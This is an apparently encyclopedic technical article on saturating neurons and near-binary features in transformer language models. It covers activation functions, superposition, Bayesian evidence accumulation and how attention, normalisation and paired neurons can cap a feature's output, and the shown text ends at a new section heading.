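# Saturating neurons and near-binary features in language models

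## What a saturating neuron is

A saturating neuron is a unit in a neural network whose output stops rising once the input holds enough evidence for the property the unit detects. The idea comes up mostly in research on language models, the networks that predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text. In this research, a *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents internally. A *near-binary feature* is one that is almost always clearly present or clearly absent, such as being Python code or being written in German.

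A neuron *saturates* when its output levels off while the evidence for a feature keeps growing. For example, a model has to infer that a passage is Python from cues such as keywords, indentation and colons at the ends of lines. One passage may contain three of these cues and another sixty. A neuron that added up the cues would respond twenty times as strongly to the second passage, although it is no more Python than the first. A saturating neuron would give about the same output for both, and over many texts its output would take roughly two values.

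Training might favour such a neuron because once a passage is almost certainly Python, further cues hardly change which token is likely to come next. How the neuron saturates is less obvious, because most neurons in today's language models have no built-in maximum. If a neuron's output has a ceiling, something else usually has to cause it.

### Inside one neuron

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at that token position, and this running total is called the *residual stream*. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and a residual stream 2,880 numbers wide, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each layer has two parts. The attention heads carry information between token positions, such as from an earlier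 `import` to the current word. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately, and its hidden units are the neurons.

In the simplest design a neuron has an input vector u and an output vector v, both as long as the residual stream. Call the residual stream x (the model first rescales it to a standard size). The neuron multiplies x and u number by number and adds up the products, usually with a constant b on top:

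z = u · x + b

This is the *pre-activation*, which is large when x points in the direction of u, so u determines what the neuron detects. A nonlinear function f, the same for every neuron in the layer, turns the pre-activation into the *activation*, a = f(z). The neuron then adds a times v to the residual stream, where later layers can use it. The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes the layer this way and calls u the key and v the value.

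A neuron passes on a single number per token, the strength a, which scales a fixed direction v. Whether a Python neuron saturates depends on how a changes as attention heads bring in more signs of Python.

The question makes better sense for a neuron than for an arbitrary direction in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that nothing in the architecture singles out particular directions of the residual stream. One could rotate it, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model. In the MLP, however, the function f acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons, though they often don't.

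### More features than dimensions

The main explanation for this failure to line up is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks with five features and only two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active much of the time, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

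*Interference* is the false signal that one feature's direction receives from other active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, although neither of those features is present. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes these false readings completely. But if all three features are present equally, their vectors cancel to zero, and no method can tell that input from one with none of them.

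A Python neuron in a real model has the same problem, since a weak reading along its input direction may be unrelated to Python. This is a reason for a neuron's output to be more on-off, separate from the question of how much evidence is enough.

Superposition also complicates the search for neurons, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated features and one feature may be spread over many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network meant to undo this mixing. It learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of just a few of them. Researchers hope that each learned direction matches one feature of the model, but Shi and colleagues stress that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee this.

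### Functions with a ceiling and functions without

Whether a neuron can level off by itself depends on its activation function f. The earliest artificial neurons had binary thresholds, as Hendrycks and Gimpel recount in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), so their output was all or nothing. The sigmoid smoothed that step into an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and tanh is the same curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Both level off as the input grows. As networks grew deeper, training with sigmoids worked less well than training with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged.

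Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the GELU, a smoothed ReLU that multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. The similar SiLU, or Swish, multiplies z by the sigmoid of z.

| Function | Formula | z = −5 | z = −1 | z = 1 | z = 5 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^−z) | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tanh | tanh(z) | −1.00 | −0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
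| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | 0.00 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| SiLU | z · sigmoid(z) | −0.03 | −0.27 | 0.73 | 4.97 | 10.00 |

Doubling the pre-activation from 5 to 10 barely changes the output of a sigmoid or tanh, but it roughly doubles the output of ReLU, GELU and SiLU, which have no upper limit. For negative inputs, ReLU is flat, and GELU and SiLU are nearly flat, dipping a little below zero and then returning towards it as the input becomes more negative. This flatness lets a neuron filter out weak interference.

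Most recent models use a more elaborate neuron, which makes the puzzle worse. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, all of which have *gated* neurons. A gated neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

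Gemma uses GELU instead of SiLU. The first factor gates the second, and since u · x can have either sign, a strong activation can be positive or negative. If g · x and u · x both grow in proportion to the evidence, doubling the evidence roughly quadruples the activation. This is realistic, because Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons in which g and u point in nearly unrelated directions but still seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking.

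*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plots the activations of one gated neuron in layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 4B. The histogram has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails on both sides, so large values occur and there is no clear sign of a ceiling. But the histogram covers whatever text the neuron received, so the neuron's response to one particular feature could still level off.

Trained models, at least small ones, also depend on those large values. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) trained language models of 9 million and 30 million parameters with the usual SiLU gate. In the 30-million-parameter models, only 5% of the gate inputs were above about 0.88, but they produced 51% of the gates' total squared output. Capping the positive side of the gate in these models after training raised the prediction loss by 0.12 from a base of about 3.55,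 and removing the positive side altogether raised it by 0.96.

However, models seem to need large values only because they were trained with an unbounded gate. Ge and colleagues also trained models from scratch with a gate that rises to a peak at 0.88 and then falls back towards zero, and their loss was within about 0.1% of the ordinary models' loss. The experiment tested gates in aggregate and didn't isolate neurons for near-binary features, which may be a small minority.

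Some current models do have a hard limit in the activation function itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek held the ungated factor between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10 throughout training. OpenAI also mentions clamping in the gated neurons of gpt-oss. DeepSeek did this to suppress extreme values that made training unstable, and *PowLU* (2026) proposes a new activation function that limits large values for much the same reason. Such a clamp has the same limits for every neuron, whatever the neuron detects. Anyone who finds activations piling up at one value in such a model should check whether that value is the clamp's limit.

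Unless it is clamped, a modern neuron's output keeps rising as long as its pre-activation does. Any levelling off must occur in the neuron's inputs or result from the combined effect of several neurons and the model's rescaling steps.

### Sharpening, saturating and thresholding

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has suggested informally that such a mechanism would be used for *sharpening*, his term for any operation that makes a smoothly varying quantity more discrete. In his example, a model counts how often the word "Section" has appeared and turns the count into a yes-or-no feature, "at least three times". Saturating and thresholding are two ways to sharpen.

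Saturating replaces a value x with min(x, t), where t is a fixed level. Nanda's example is a feature he calls `is_python_code`. Knowing that a text is Python changes which tokens are likely and which further features are worth looking for. The natural way to detect Python is for attention heads to search for typical signs such as `for`, `while`, `yield` and the pattern of whitespace. The amount of evidence will differ widely between passages, but the right response to a lot of evidence is nearly the same as to an enormous amount. So if the feature raises the probability of Python-specific tokens, it should stop growing at some point.

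Thresholding replaces x with max(x, t), so the output stays at t until the evidence x exceeds t. This is useful if part of the model should activate only when the text is almost certainly Python.

With t = 5, saturating maps passages with 3, 5, 12 and 60 cues to 3, 5, 5 and 5. Thresholding maps them to 5, 5, 12 and 60, or to 0, 0, 7 and 55 after subtracting the constant 5. A single ReLU neuron with b = −5 computes that last series exactly, so thresholding is built into the standard neuron, but saturating is not. Combining the two, with a threshold at one level and a cap slightly higher, would give one value for nearly all prose and another for nearly all code.

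This account is persuasive, but it is a conjecture. Nanda proposed it while brainstorming what MLP layers should be able to do in theory, and he warned that his list of ideas had little validation from data. He also noted that most of his intuitions came from ReLU neurons, whereas language models use GELU and similar functions. The example shows that a saturating Python neuron would be useful, but whether trained models contain one has to be tested.

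### The sentiment unit and three separate claims

The oldest evidence for near-binary units in language models comes from recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers. Recurrent networks read text one step at a time and update a memory at each step. In the most successful type, the LSTM, sigmoid gates control what each memory cell keeps, takes in and outputs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained such networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They found cells that switched on inside quotation marks or comments. One cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100.

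Karpathy and colleagues also measured saturation directly, counting a gate as saturated when its value was below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the upper two layers of a three-layer network, many gates were nearly always at an extreme. This was not true of the first layer, and the researchers could not explain why. Their measure is based on how close a gate's value is to the limits built into its activation function, and doesn't involve the amount of evidence for anything.

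Two years later, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. When they ran it on IMDB film reviews, they found one unit whose final value tracked sentiment. The histogram of that value had two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

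Calling this a saturating unit involves three different claims, and the experiment supports them to very different degrees.

The 92.30% accuracy establishes that the unit separates two classes well, but it is no evidence that the unit's output levels off, because a threshold's accuracy depends only on the order of the values. Stretching the high values to a thousand times their size, or squashing them together without changing their order, would leave the accuracy the same if the threshold moved to match.

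Another claim is that the distribution is *bimodal*, meaning it has two peaks. The histogram shows this for IMDB reviews, but two peaks can arise without any levelling off. If prose contains no Python cues and most code contains about ten, a plain ReLU neuron will show one peak at zero and another further up, yet a file with sixty cues will still activate it six times as strongly as a file with ten. The film reviews were labelled only positive or negative, so the choice of texts may account for part of the gap between the peaks. A bounded function can also turn a distribution with one peak into a distribution with two. If the inputs to tanh follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, about 62% of the outputs land beyond ±0.9, split between the two ends.

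A saturating neuron's output stops rising as evidence accumulates. Testing for this requires varying the amount of evidence within a single class, for example by giving the model one enthusiastic sentence, then three, then ten, and checking whether the output flattens. Radford and colleagues did not do this. They also applied tanh to the final memory values before using them as features, which confined those features to the range from −1 to 1 whatever the network had learned, so a plateau in them would have been hard to interpret.

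A neuron can also saturate without its activations piling up at the ceiling in a given sample. For example, a neuron that levels off at twenty cues will show no pile-up if most code in the sample has between five and fifteen.

The three claims leave open whether the rest of the network uses the unit. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale. Classification accuracy supports only a claim near the bottom of the scale, that someone can read the feature off the activations. A claim that the network uses the feature is higher up and requires an intervention. The most common intervention is *ablation*, in which a researcher replaces a neuron's activation with zero or its average value and measures how the model's predictions change. Radford and colleagues instead fixed the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews were largely favourable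 at 1 and largely hostile at −1, so the network responds to the unit's two extremes. Radford and colleagues did not test whether it would write anything different at 0.6 than at 0.9.

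## Why evidence for a yes-or-no property should level off

Nanda conjectured that a model should respond to a lot of evidence for Python in nearly the same way as to an enormous amount. Probability theory makes this precise by giving the best response to any number of cues. That response levels off, but more gradually than min(x, t) and at different points for different tokens.

### Adding up the cues

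Let p be the probability that a passage is Python, given the text so far. The calculation is simplest with the *odds*, p / (1 − p). By Bayes' rule, each cue multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the cue occurs in Python than in other text. Taking logarithms (natural ones throughout) turns the multiplication into addition. If the cues are independent within each kind of text, then

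log-odds = log(prior odds) + log(ratio of cue 1) + log(ratio of cue 2) + …

The sigmoid function turns the log-odds back into the probability p.

Suppose that 5% of passages are Python and that each cue is 8 times as likely to appear in a Python passage as in any other. For now, we ignore missing cues. The log-odds start at log(0.05 / 0.95), or −2.94, and each cue adds log 8, or 2.08. With 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cues, the probability of Python is about 0.05, 0.30, 0.77, 0.96 and 0.995. After that the probability can barely rise, although the log-odds keep climbing, to about 122 at sixty cues.

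A neuron's pre-activation, u · x + b, can represent the log-odds of a yes-or-no property, with the likelihood ratios in the weights u and the prior in b. Whether the neuron should pass this total on unchanged or level it off depends on how the rest of the model uses it.

### What the next token requires

A model that is unsure whether a passage is Python does best to average two predictions, weighted by their probabilities:

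P(token) = p × P(token in Python) + (1 − p) × P(token elsewhere)

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the general form of this mixture to explain how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. In their account, each document has a hidden "concept", and the ideal prediction averages over all possible concepts. They proved that the right concept comes to dominate the average as examples accumulate, provided the concepts are distinct enough and the model has fitted its training distribution exactly.

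The raw total of evidence enters the mixture only through p. If a token is r times likelier in Python than elsewhere, the mixture gives it 1 + p(r − 1) times its probability elsewhere. Language models score each token with a *logit*, and adding an amount to a logit multiplies the token's weight by the exponential of that amount. So the ideal boost to the logit is

boost = log(1 + p(r − 1))

| Cues | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 60 |
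|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of Python | −2.9 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 121.8 |
| Probability of Python | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| Boost, r = 2 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Boost, r = 100 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Boost, r = 10,000 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Boost, r = 1/100 | −0.05 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −3.1 | −4.2 | −4.6 |

The boost should never exceed log r, which is 4.6 for a token 100 times more likely in Python. A neuron that added 1.15 per cue without limit would give the right boost at four cues, but at sixty it would add 69 and multiply the token's weight by about 10^30. The model would then predict that token with near certainty, even if the token makes up only 1% of Python code.

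The mixture gives any Python continuation at least p times the probability that a pure Python predictor would give it. So if the passage is Python, the mixture's total extra loss over the rest of the passage is at most log(1/p), which is 3.0 with no cues, 0.26 with two and 0.005 with four. A neuron that distinguishes four cues from sixty would therefore barely reduce the loss.

Below the ceiling, however, the exact strength matters, especially for tokens that are rare outside Python. Suppose the model has seen one cue and predicts as if the passage were certainly not Python. If a token with r = 2 comes next, the loss is 0.26 higher than necessary. For r = 100 the extra loss is 3.4, and for r = 10,000 it is 8.0. A token that hardly ever occurs outside Python should get most of its boost while Python is still less likely than not.

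Plotted against the log-odds, the boost for such a token is a ramp with rounded corners. It stays near zero until the log-odds reach about −log r, then rises almost one for one with them and flattens out when they reach about zero, so it shows both thresholding and saturation. For tokens that Python makes rarer, such as many English words, the ramp slopes downwards and starts only when the log-odds are around zero, which is why the last row of the table is still falling at four cues.

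A single neuron can't follow all these ramps, because its output direction v moves the logits in fixed proportions. With one cue, the ideal boost is 37% of its maximum for r = 2, 74% for r = 100 and 87% for r = 10,000. But every ramp starts at 0% of its maximum and ends at 100%. If the activation is 0 when Python is ruled out and 1 when it is certain, and v adds log r to each token's logit, the neuron gives every token exactly the right boost in both cases. This seems to be the best reason to expect a neuron with two values, but it is a good reason only if intermediate probabilities are uncommon.

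### Why the probabilities gather at the ends

They quickly become uncommon as a passage gets longer if missing cues also count as evidence. Suppose each line of Python has a 40% chance of containing a cue, and each line of other text has a 5% chance. A cue still adds 2.08 to the log-odds, but a line without one now subtracts 0.46. On average, the log-odds rise by 0.56 per line in Python and fall by 0.33 per line in other text.

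After 10 lines, 59% of Python passages and 9% of other passages still have a probability of being Python between 0.05 and 0.95. After 40 lines, only 1.4% of Python passages and 0.07% of others do. The log-odds still vary widely at that point. They average 19 in Python, with a standard deviation of about 8, and −16 in other text. The sigmoid maps nearly all of these log-odds to probabilities close to 0 or 1.

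Some cues settle a yes-or-no question at once. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on toy texts, half about a Mr. Dursley and half about a Mr. Wonka. Once the name had appeared in a text, the model predicted it with high confidence. Riechers and colleagues expect real text to contain both immediate and gradual evidence, with models working out a text's language, genre, author and attitude at different speeds.

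### Do trained models behave this way?

The closest match comes from small models and artificial data. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences of coin tosses. One model was trained on coins that came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, so a coin's bias was a yes-or-no property. The other was trained on coins for which all biases were equally likely. Both models closely followed the ideal predictor for their own kind of coin. On the same test sequences, the first model's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, against a theoretical difference of 2.290. When they mixed three families of more complicated sequences without labelling them, four-layer models came within about 0.005 bits per token of the ideal mixture after only four tokens.

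These models had at most 26 million parameters, and the researchers caution that a matching loss doesn't prove that a network computes the probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* provides more direct evidence. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states. They could read the ideal probabilities of the three states from the residual stream with a linear function, and the readings reproduced a fractal pattern of intermediate values. When they shuffled the probabilities between inputs, the pattern disappeared. So this model did represent something like p, including its intermediate values, which were useful for its task because the hidden state kept changing.

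The best support from a real language model is for the claim that evidence adds up. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same way. The probability followed a sigmoid curve as examples accumulated. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, as extra evidence would. Predictions from a fitted formula correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data.

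This plateau occurs only because a probability can't exceed 1, so it isn't evidence about neurons that level off. The model had to answer yes or no, and the researchers' formula treats the persona-matching answer as equivalent to the persona. The ideal difference between the two logits is then the log-odds, which have no ceiling. The argument for a ceiling applies to tokens that can appear in both kinds of text, as most tokens can with Python and prose.

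Other experiments contradict the claim that language models are exact Bayesian reasoners. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a consequence of Bayes' rule for data whose order doesn't matter. If a model invents further data points and then predicts, its average prediction should stay the same, because it has learned nothing new. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this in some settings, mainly when the invented sequences were long. One plausible reason the coin experiments came out differently is that Feder and Urbanke tested models on the kind of data those models had trained on, which was not the case for the general language models.

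Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found another departure from Bayesian updating. They asked models questions such as 4 × 28 + 15 and gave them an answer from an outside source, such as a calculator falsely reporting 137. A Bayesian reasoner would add the report's evidence to its prior log-odds. On arithmetic, the models gave their prior log-odds only 0.20 to 0.65 of the proper weight, and repeated reports had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

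Bigelow and colleagues also found that evidence grew less than proportionally with the number of examples N, roughly as N to a power below 1. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) includes a similar slowdown in its model of how language models infer structure from a prompt. The amount of evidence is harder to predict for ordinary prose, and *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that the evidence a model gathers "varies enormously" with the particular text.

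None of this weakens the case for levelling off much, since that case requires only that more cues eventually push p close to 1. But growth that is merely slowing can look like levelling off. If evidence grows with the square root of the number of cues, going from 16 cues to 64 only doubles it, yet it never stops growing.

### Cues that overlap

The cues in real code are far from independent. A colon at the end of a line usually comes with an indented line below it, so a detector that counts both in full counts some evidence twice. A naive Bayes classifier has the same flaw because it treats its features as independent. *Over Confidence in Naive Bayes* (2017) points out that repeating every feature makes such a classifier more confident, even though the copies add no information.

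*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard formula for the size of the effect. If the errors of k reports follow bell curves with equal spread and correlation ρ, the reports carry as much information as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, sixty reports are equivalent to about 3.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above about 3.3. Applied loosely to the Python example, the formula limits the evidence itself, so sixty overlapping cues would justify a probability of about 0.98, however large the naive total.

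An output that levels off makes this kind of double counting nearly harmless when the correct probability is already high. For a token with r = 100, the boost at a probability of 0.98 is only about 0.02 below the boost at certainty, so the naive total of 122 makes little difference. If the neuron output that total instead, the whole error would reach the logits. The ceiling doesn't help when the correct probability is low. For example, if three cues are really one cue in three forms, the naive probability is 0.96 and the correct one is 0.30.

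A ceiling on how much evidence counts can also be too low. Shao and colleagues gave language models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them to count each source only once. When the reports from each source were in fact independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the exact probability because they ignored useful evidence.

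### When two values are not enough

So far the passage has been either Python or not from beginning to end, but web pages often switch between explanation and code. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) derives the best way to add up evidence when its source may change at any step with probability H. The log-odds carried over to the next step then level off at log((1 − H) / H). If H is 0.01, the limit is 4.6, because even someone certain of the current source can be only 99% sure that it will be the same at the next step.

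This ceiling applies to the running total and lets the estimate reverse quickly. Suppose a long stretch of Python ends and each new cue is 8 times more likely in prose than in Python. With H = 0.01, the third such cue brings the probability of Python below one half. A detector that had added up sixty Python cues without a limit would need 59 such cues to do the same.

Whether a model learns such a limit probably depends on whether its training texts change in this way. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sources that never changed, then replaced the source after 256 tokens. At token 1,024, the models' loss was still about 0.35 bits per token higher than it would have been without the change, almost exactly what the theory predicts for a predictor that assumes the source never changes.

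At the boundaries in a mixed document, it is uncertain whether the next token belongs to code or to prose. If both are equally likely, a token with r = 100 should gain 3.9 of its possible 4.6, while a word with r = 1/100 should lose only 0.7 of its possible 4.6. Neither "on" nor "off" keeps both kinds of token likely. A neuron at an intermediate strength would be useful here, even if such positions make up a small part of the text.

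Many properties, such as the number of open brackets, the position in a line and the warmth of a film review, can take more than two values. Enough text can make it nearly certain that a review is mildly favourable, and more text then won't change a model's estimate much. The output should settle at an intermediate value, different from the one for a rave review. It would level off within each review but take a range of values across many reviews.

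Uncertainty about a graded property also eventually shrinks more slowly than uncertainty about a yes-or-no property, so late evidence keeps some of its value for much longer. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of tosses from coins with several possible biases. With few possible biases, the extra loss from not knowing the coin's bias eventually shrinks exponentially. As the number of possible biases grows without limit, the extra loss after n tosses approaches 1/(2n), so halving it takes twice as many tosses.

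Even for a clear yes-or-no property, neurons that supply partial evidence should stay graded, and levelling off should happen only at a later stage that combines their outputs. Suppose one neuron responds to two keyword cues and another to two indentation cues, and each levels off after its first cue. Their combined output can then reflect at most two cues. In the Python example, two cues give a probability of 0.77, while all four would give 0.995.

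## How a transformer produces a ceiling

A modern neuron's output has no upper limit, so a ceiling has to come from other mechanisms in the transformer. Attention can average over cues or switch a head on and off, the rescaling before each layer can compress large values, and neurons can cancel each other's growth. These mechanisms level off at different speeds, and most would be hard to detect by looking at a single neuron.

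### Averaging over the cues

At each token position, an attention head scores every position up to the current one. Softmax turns these scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The head computes a vector called a *value* from each of those positions and outputs the weighted average of these vectors. Since the weights are positive and sum to 1, the output in each coordinate can't exceed the largest of the values in that coordinate, however many cues there are.

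Suppose a head detects the token `yield`. It gives a score of 0 to every `yield` and to the start token, a marker that many models place before the text, and a very low score to everything else. Each `yield` has a value of 1 along some "evidence for Python" direction, and the start token has a value of 0. With n occurrences of `yield`, each of the n + 1 tokens gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), so the output is

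n / (n + 1)

For 3, 5, 12 and 60 occurrences of the cue, the output is 0.75, 0.83, 0.92 and 0.98. Going from 3 occurrences to 60 raises the output by less than a third, and a neuron that takes this output as input levels off too.

Training can move the bend by changing the start token's score. If the exponential of that score is 10 instead of 1, the output becomes n / (n + 10), which is 0.23 for 3 cues, 0.55 for 12 and 0.86 for 60. In either case, the output approaches the ceiling slowly. Halving the remaining gap takes about twice as many cues, whereas each new cue closes most of the remaining gap for the ideal probability of Python.

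This ceiling applies before the model has combined different kinds of evidence, so it could discard useful information. However, the outputs of separate heads for `yield`, `def` and indentation still add up, to a maximum of 3. Each head mainly discards repetitions of its own cue, which are likely to carry overlapping information.

Long texts cause a different problem because irrelevant tokens get small but nonzero weights. If each one scores 5 below a `yield`, its weight is e^−5, or 0.0067, times that of a `yield`. A thousand of them together count as much as 6.7 occurrences of `yield`, so three actual occurrences produce 3 / (3 + 1 + 6.7), or 0.28, instead of 0.75. The head's output therefore depends partly on how densely the cues occur.

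### Rescaling the residual stream

Before each attention or MLP part, the model rescales the residual stream. Many recent language models do this with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, rewrites RMSNorm in a form that makes the ceiling visible. If one entry has the value e, the rest of the vector has length R, and the stream is C numbers wide, the rescaled entry is

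√C × e / √(e² + R²)

Before the model multiplies each entry by a learned factor, no entry of the RMSNorm output can exceed √C, where C is the width of the residual stream. For gpt-oss-120b, whose stream is 2,880 wide, the limit is about 54. RMSNorm rescales the vector based only on its length, so the same limit applies to evidence stored along any direction.

With R = 5 and the constant √C left out, evidence values of 1, 5 and 20 become 0.20, 0.71 and 0.97. Quadrupling the evidence from 5 to 20 raises the rescaled value by only 37%.

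However, this matters only when the evidence is comparable in size to everything else in the residual stream. When e is a third of R, the result is only 5% below a straight line. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the outputs of normalisation layers against their inputs in three trained transformers, for image recognition, speech and image generation. In the deeper layers, the plots were S-shaped, much like tanh. But about 99% of the points lay on the nearly straight middle part, and the squashing mostly affected a few entries with extreme values. These were not language models, and the plots show single entries rather than features. Still, a Python feature that shares a wide stream with many others will probably pass through almost unchanged.

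A feature large enough to level off would also shrink the others, since RMSNorm divides the whole vector by the same number. With R = 5, evidence of 1, 5 and 20 reduces the rest of the stream to 98%, 71% and 24% of the size it would have without that evidence. Models seem to use this effect. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that a few extreme values serve to rescale everything else, and reports that training diverged early when the researchers clipped the residual stream at 100 or below.

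Replacing every normalisation layer with tanh(αx), where α is a learned number, gives a ceiling without this side effect because tanh limits each entry separately. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters this way, and the final training loss was within 0.01 of the loss with RMSNorm.

### Neurons that cancel each other's growth

Two neurons can produce a ceiling that neither has alone. Let x be the evidence along one input direction (here a single number, not the whole residual stream). Two ReLU neurons read this direction, with constants of −1 and −2. The first writes along an output direction v, and the second writes along −v. Together they add this amount of v:

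ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2)

| Evidence x | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 59 |
| Second neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 58 |
| Total along v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two neurons' total output along v is 0 up to x = 1 and exactly 1 from x = 2 onward. A histogram of either neuron's activations would show a long tail and no sign of saturation, because the ceiling appears only when their outputs along v are added.

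Ablation can also mislead here. Setting the second neuron to zero removes the Python feature's ceiling but leaves the feature itself, so at x = 60 the model receives 59 instead of 1. The damage could be large, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model relies on the second neuron to detect Python.

The cancellation has to be precise. If the second neuron's output is 5% too weak, the total at x = 60 is 3.9 and keeps rising by 0.05 for each unit of evidence. The error matters less if an averaging head has already compressed the evidence into a narrow range. With GELU instead of ReLU, the corners are rounded and the total overshoots slightly, reaching 1.11 at x = 3 before settling towards 1.

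One neuron is enough if the residual stream already contains the evidence along v. The neuron reads v, subtracts a threshold t and writes along −v. Ignoring the rescaling step, what remains is

x − ReLU(x − t) = min(x, t)

This is exactly the function that Nanda gave for saturating.

Trained models contain neurons with roughly this wiring. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron that removes the direction it detects a *depletion neuron*, and one that adds more of it an *enrichment neuron*. In all 12 models they studied, enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards depletion. But they classified neurons by their weights alone, and the directions of those weights aren't enough to tell whether a depletion neuron caps a feature or deletes it.

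### What gated neurons change

Most current models use gated neurons, usually with a SiLU gate (the SwiGLU design), which multiply two readings of the residual stream. Averaging heads and rescaling steps still produce a ceiling in these models because they limit the evidence before it reaches the neuron. The product of the two readings levels off if both factors do.

Cancellation is harder with gated neurons. A pair of them still produces a ceiling if the ungated factor u · x stays constant as the evidence grows. But if both factors grow with the evidence above each neuron's threshold, the ceiling can disappear. For example, if the gate is simplified to a ReLU and the thresholds are 1 and 2, the neurons output (t − 1)² and (t − 2)² when the evidence t is above 2. Their difference is 2t − 3, which grows without limit.

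Holding the total at 1 from x = 3 onwards takes three such neurons, with thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 and output weights of ½, −1 and ½. At x = 60 their contributions are 1,740.5, −3,364 and 1,624.5. An error of one part in a thousand in any of these would change the total by more than 1, the height of the ceiling. A gated model that needs a ceiling over a wide range of evidence is therefore more likely to limit the evidence before it reaches the neurons. *PowLU* attributes the extreme values that make training unstable to the same quadratic growth.

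Because the product can take either sign, it can also make a two-valued gate hard to see. Suppose the gate detects Python, and the ungated factor is positive when a keyword is likely to come next and negative when it is unlikely. On Python text the neuron will then sometimes add v and sometimes subtract it, so its activations will spread across both sides of zero even if the gate takes only two values.

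A ceiling on the gate makes extreme values smaller, but the product still has no ceiling because the ungated factor can grow. When *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* replaced the SiLU gate with a sigmoid, the largest values at the end of training were much lower than with SwiGLU. Ge and colleagues trained 30-million-parameter models with a bounded gate. In those models, the 4% of gate inputs beyond the gate's peak produced only 8% of the gates' total squared output, compared with 51% from such inputs in the ordinary models.

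### A threshold made from attention

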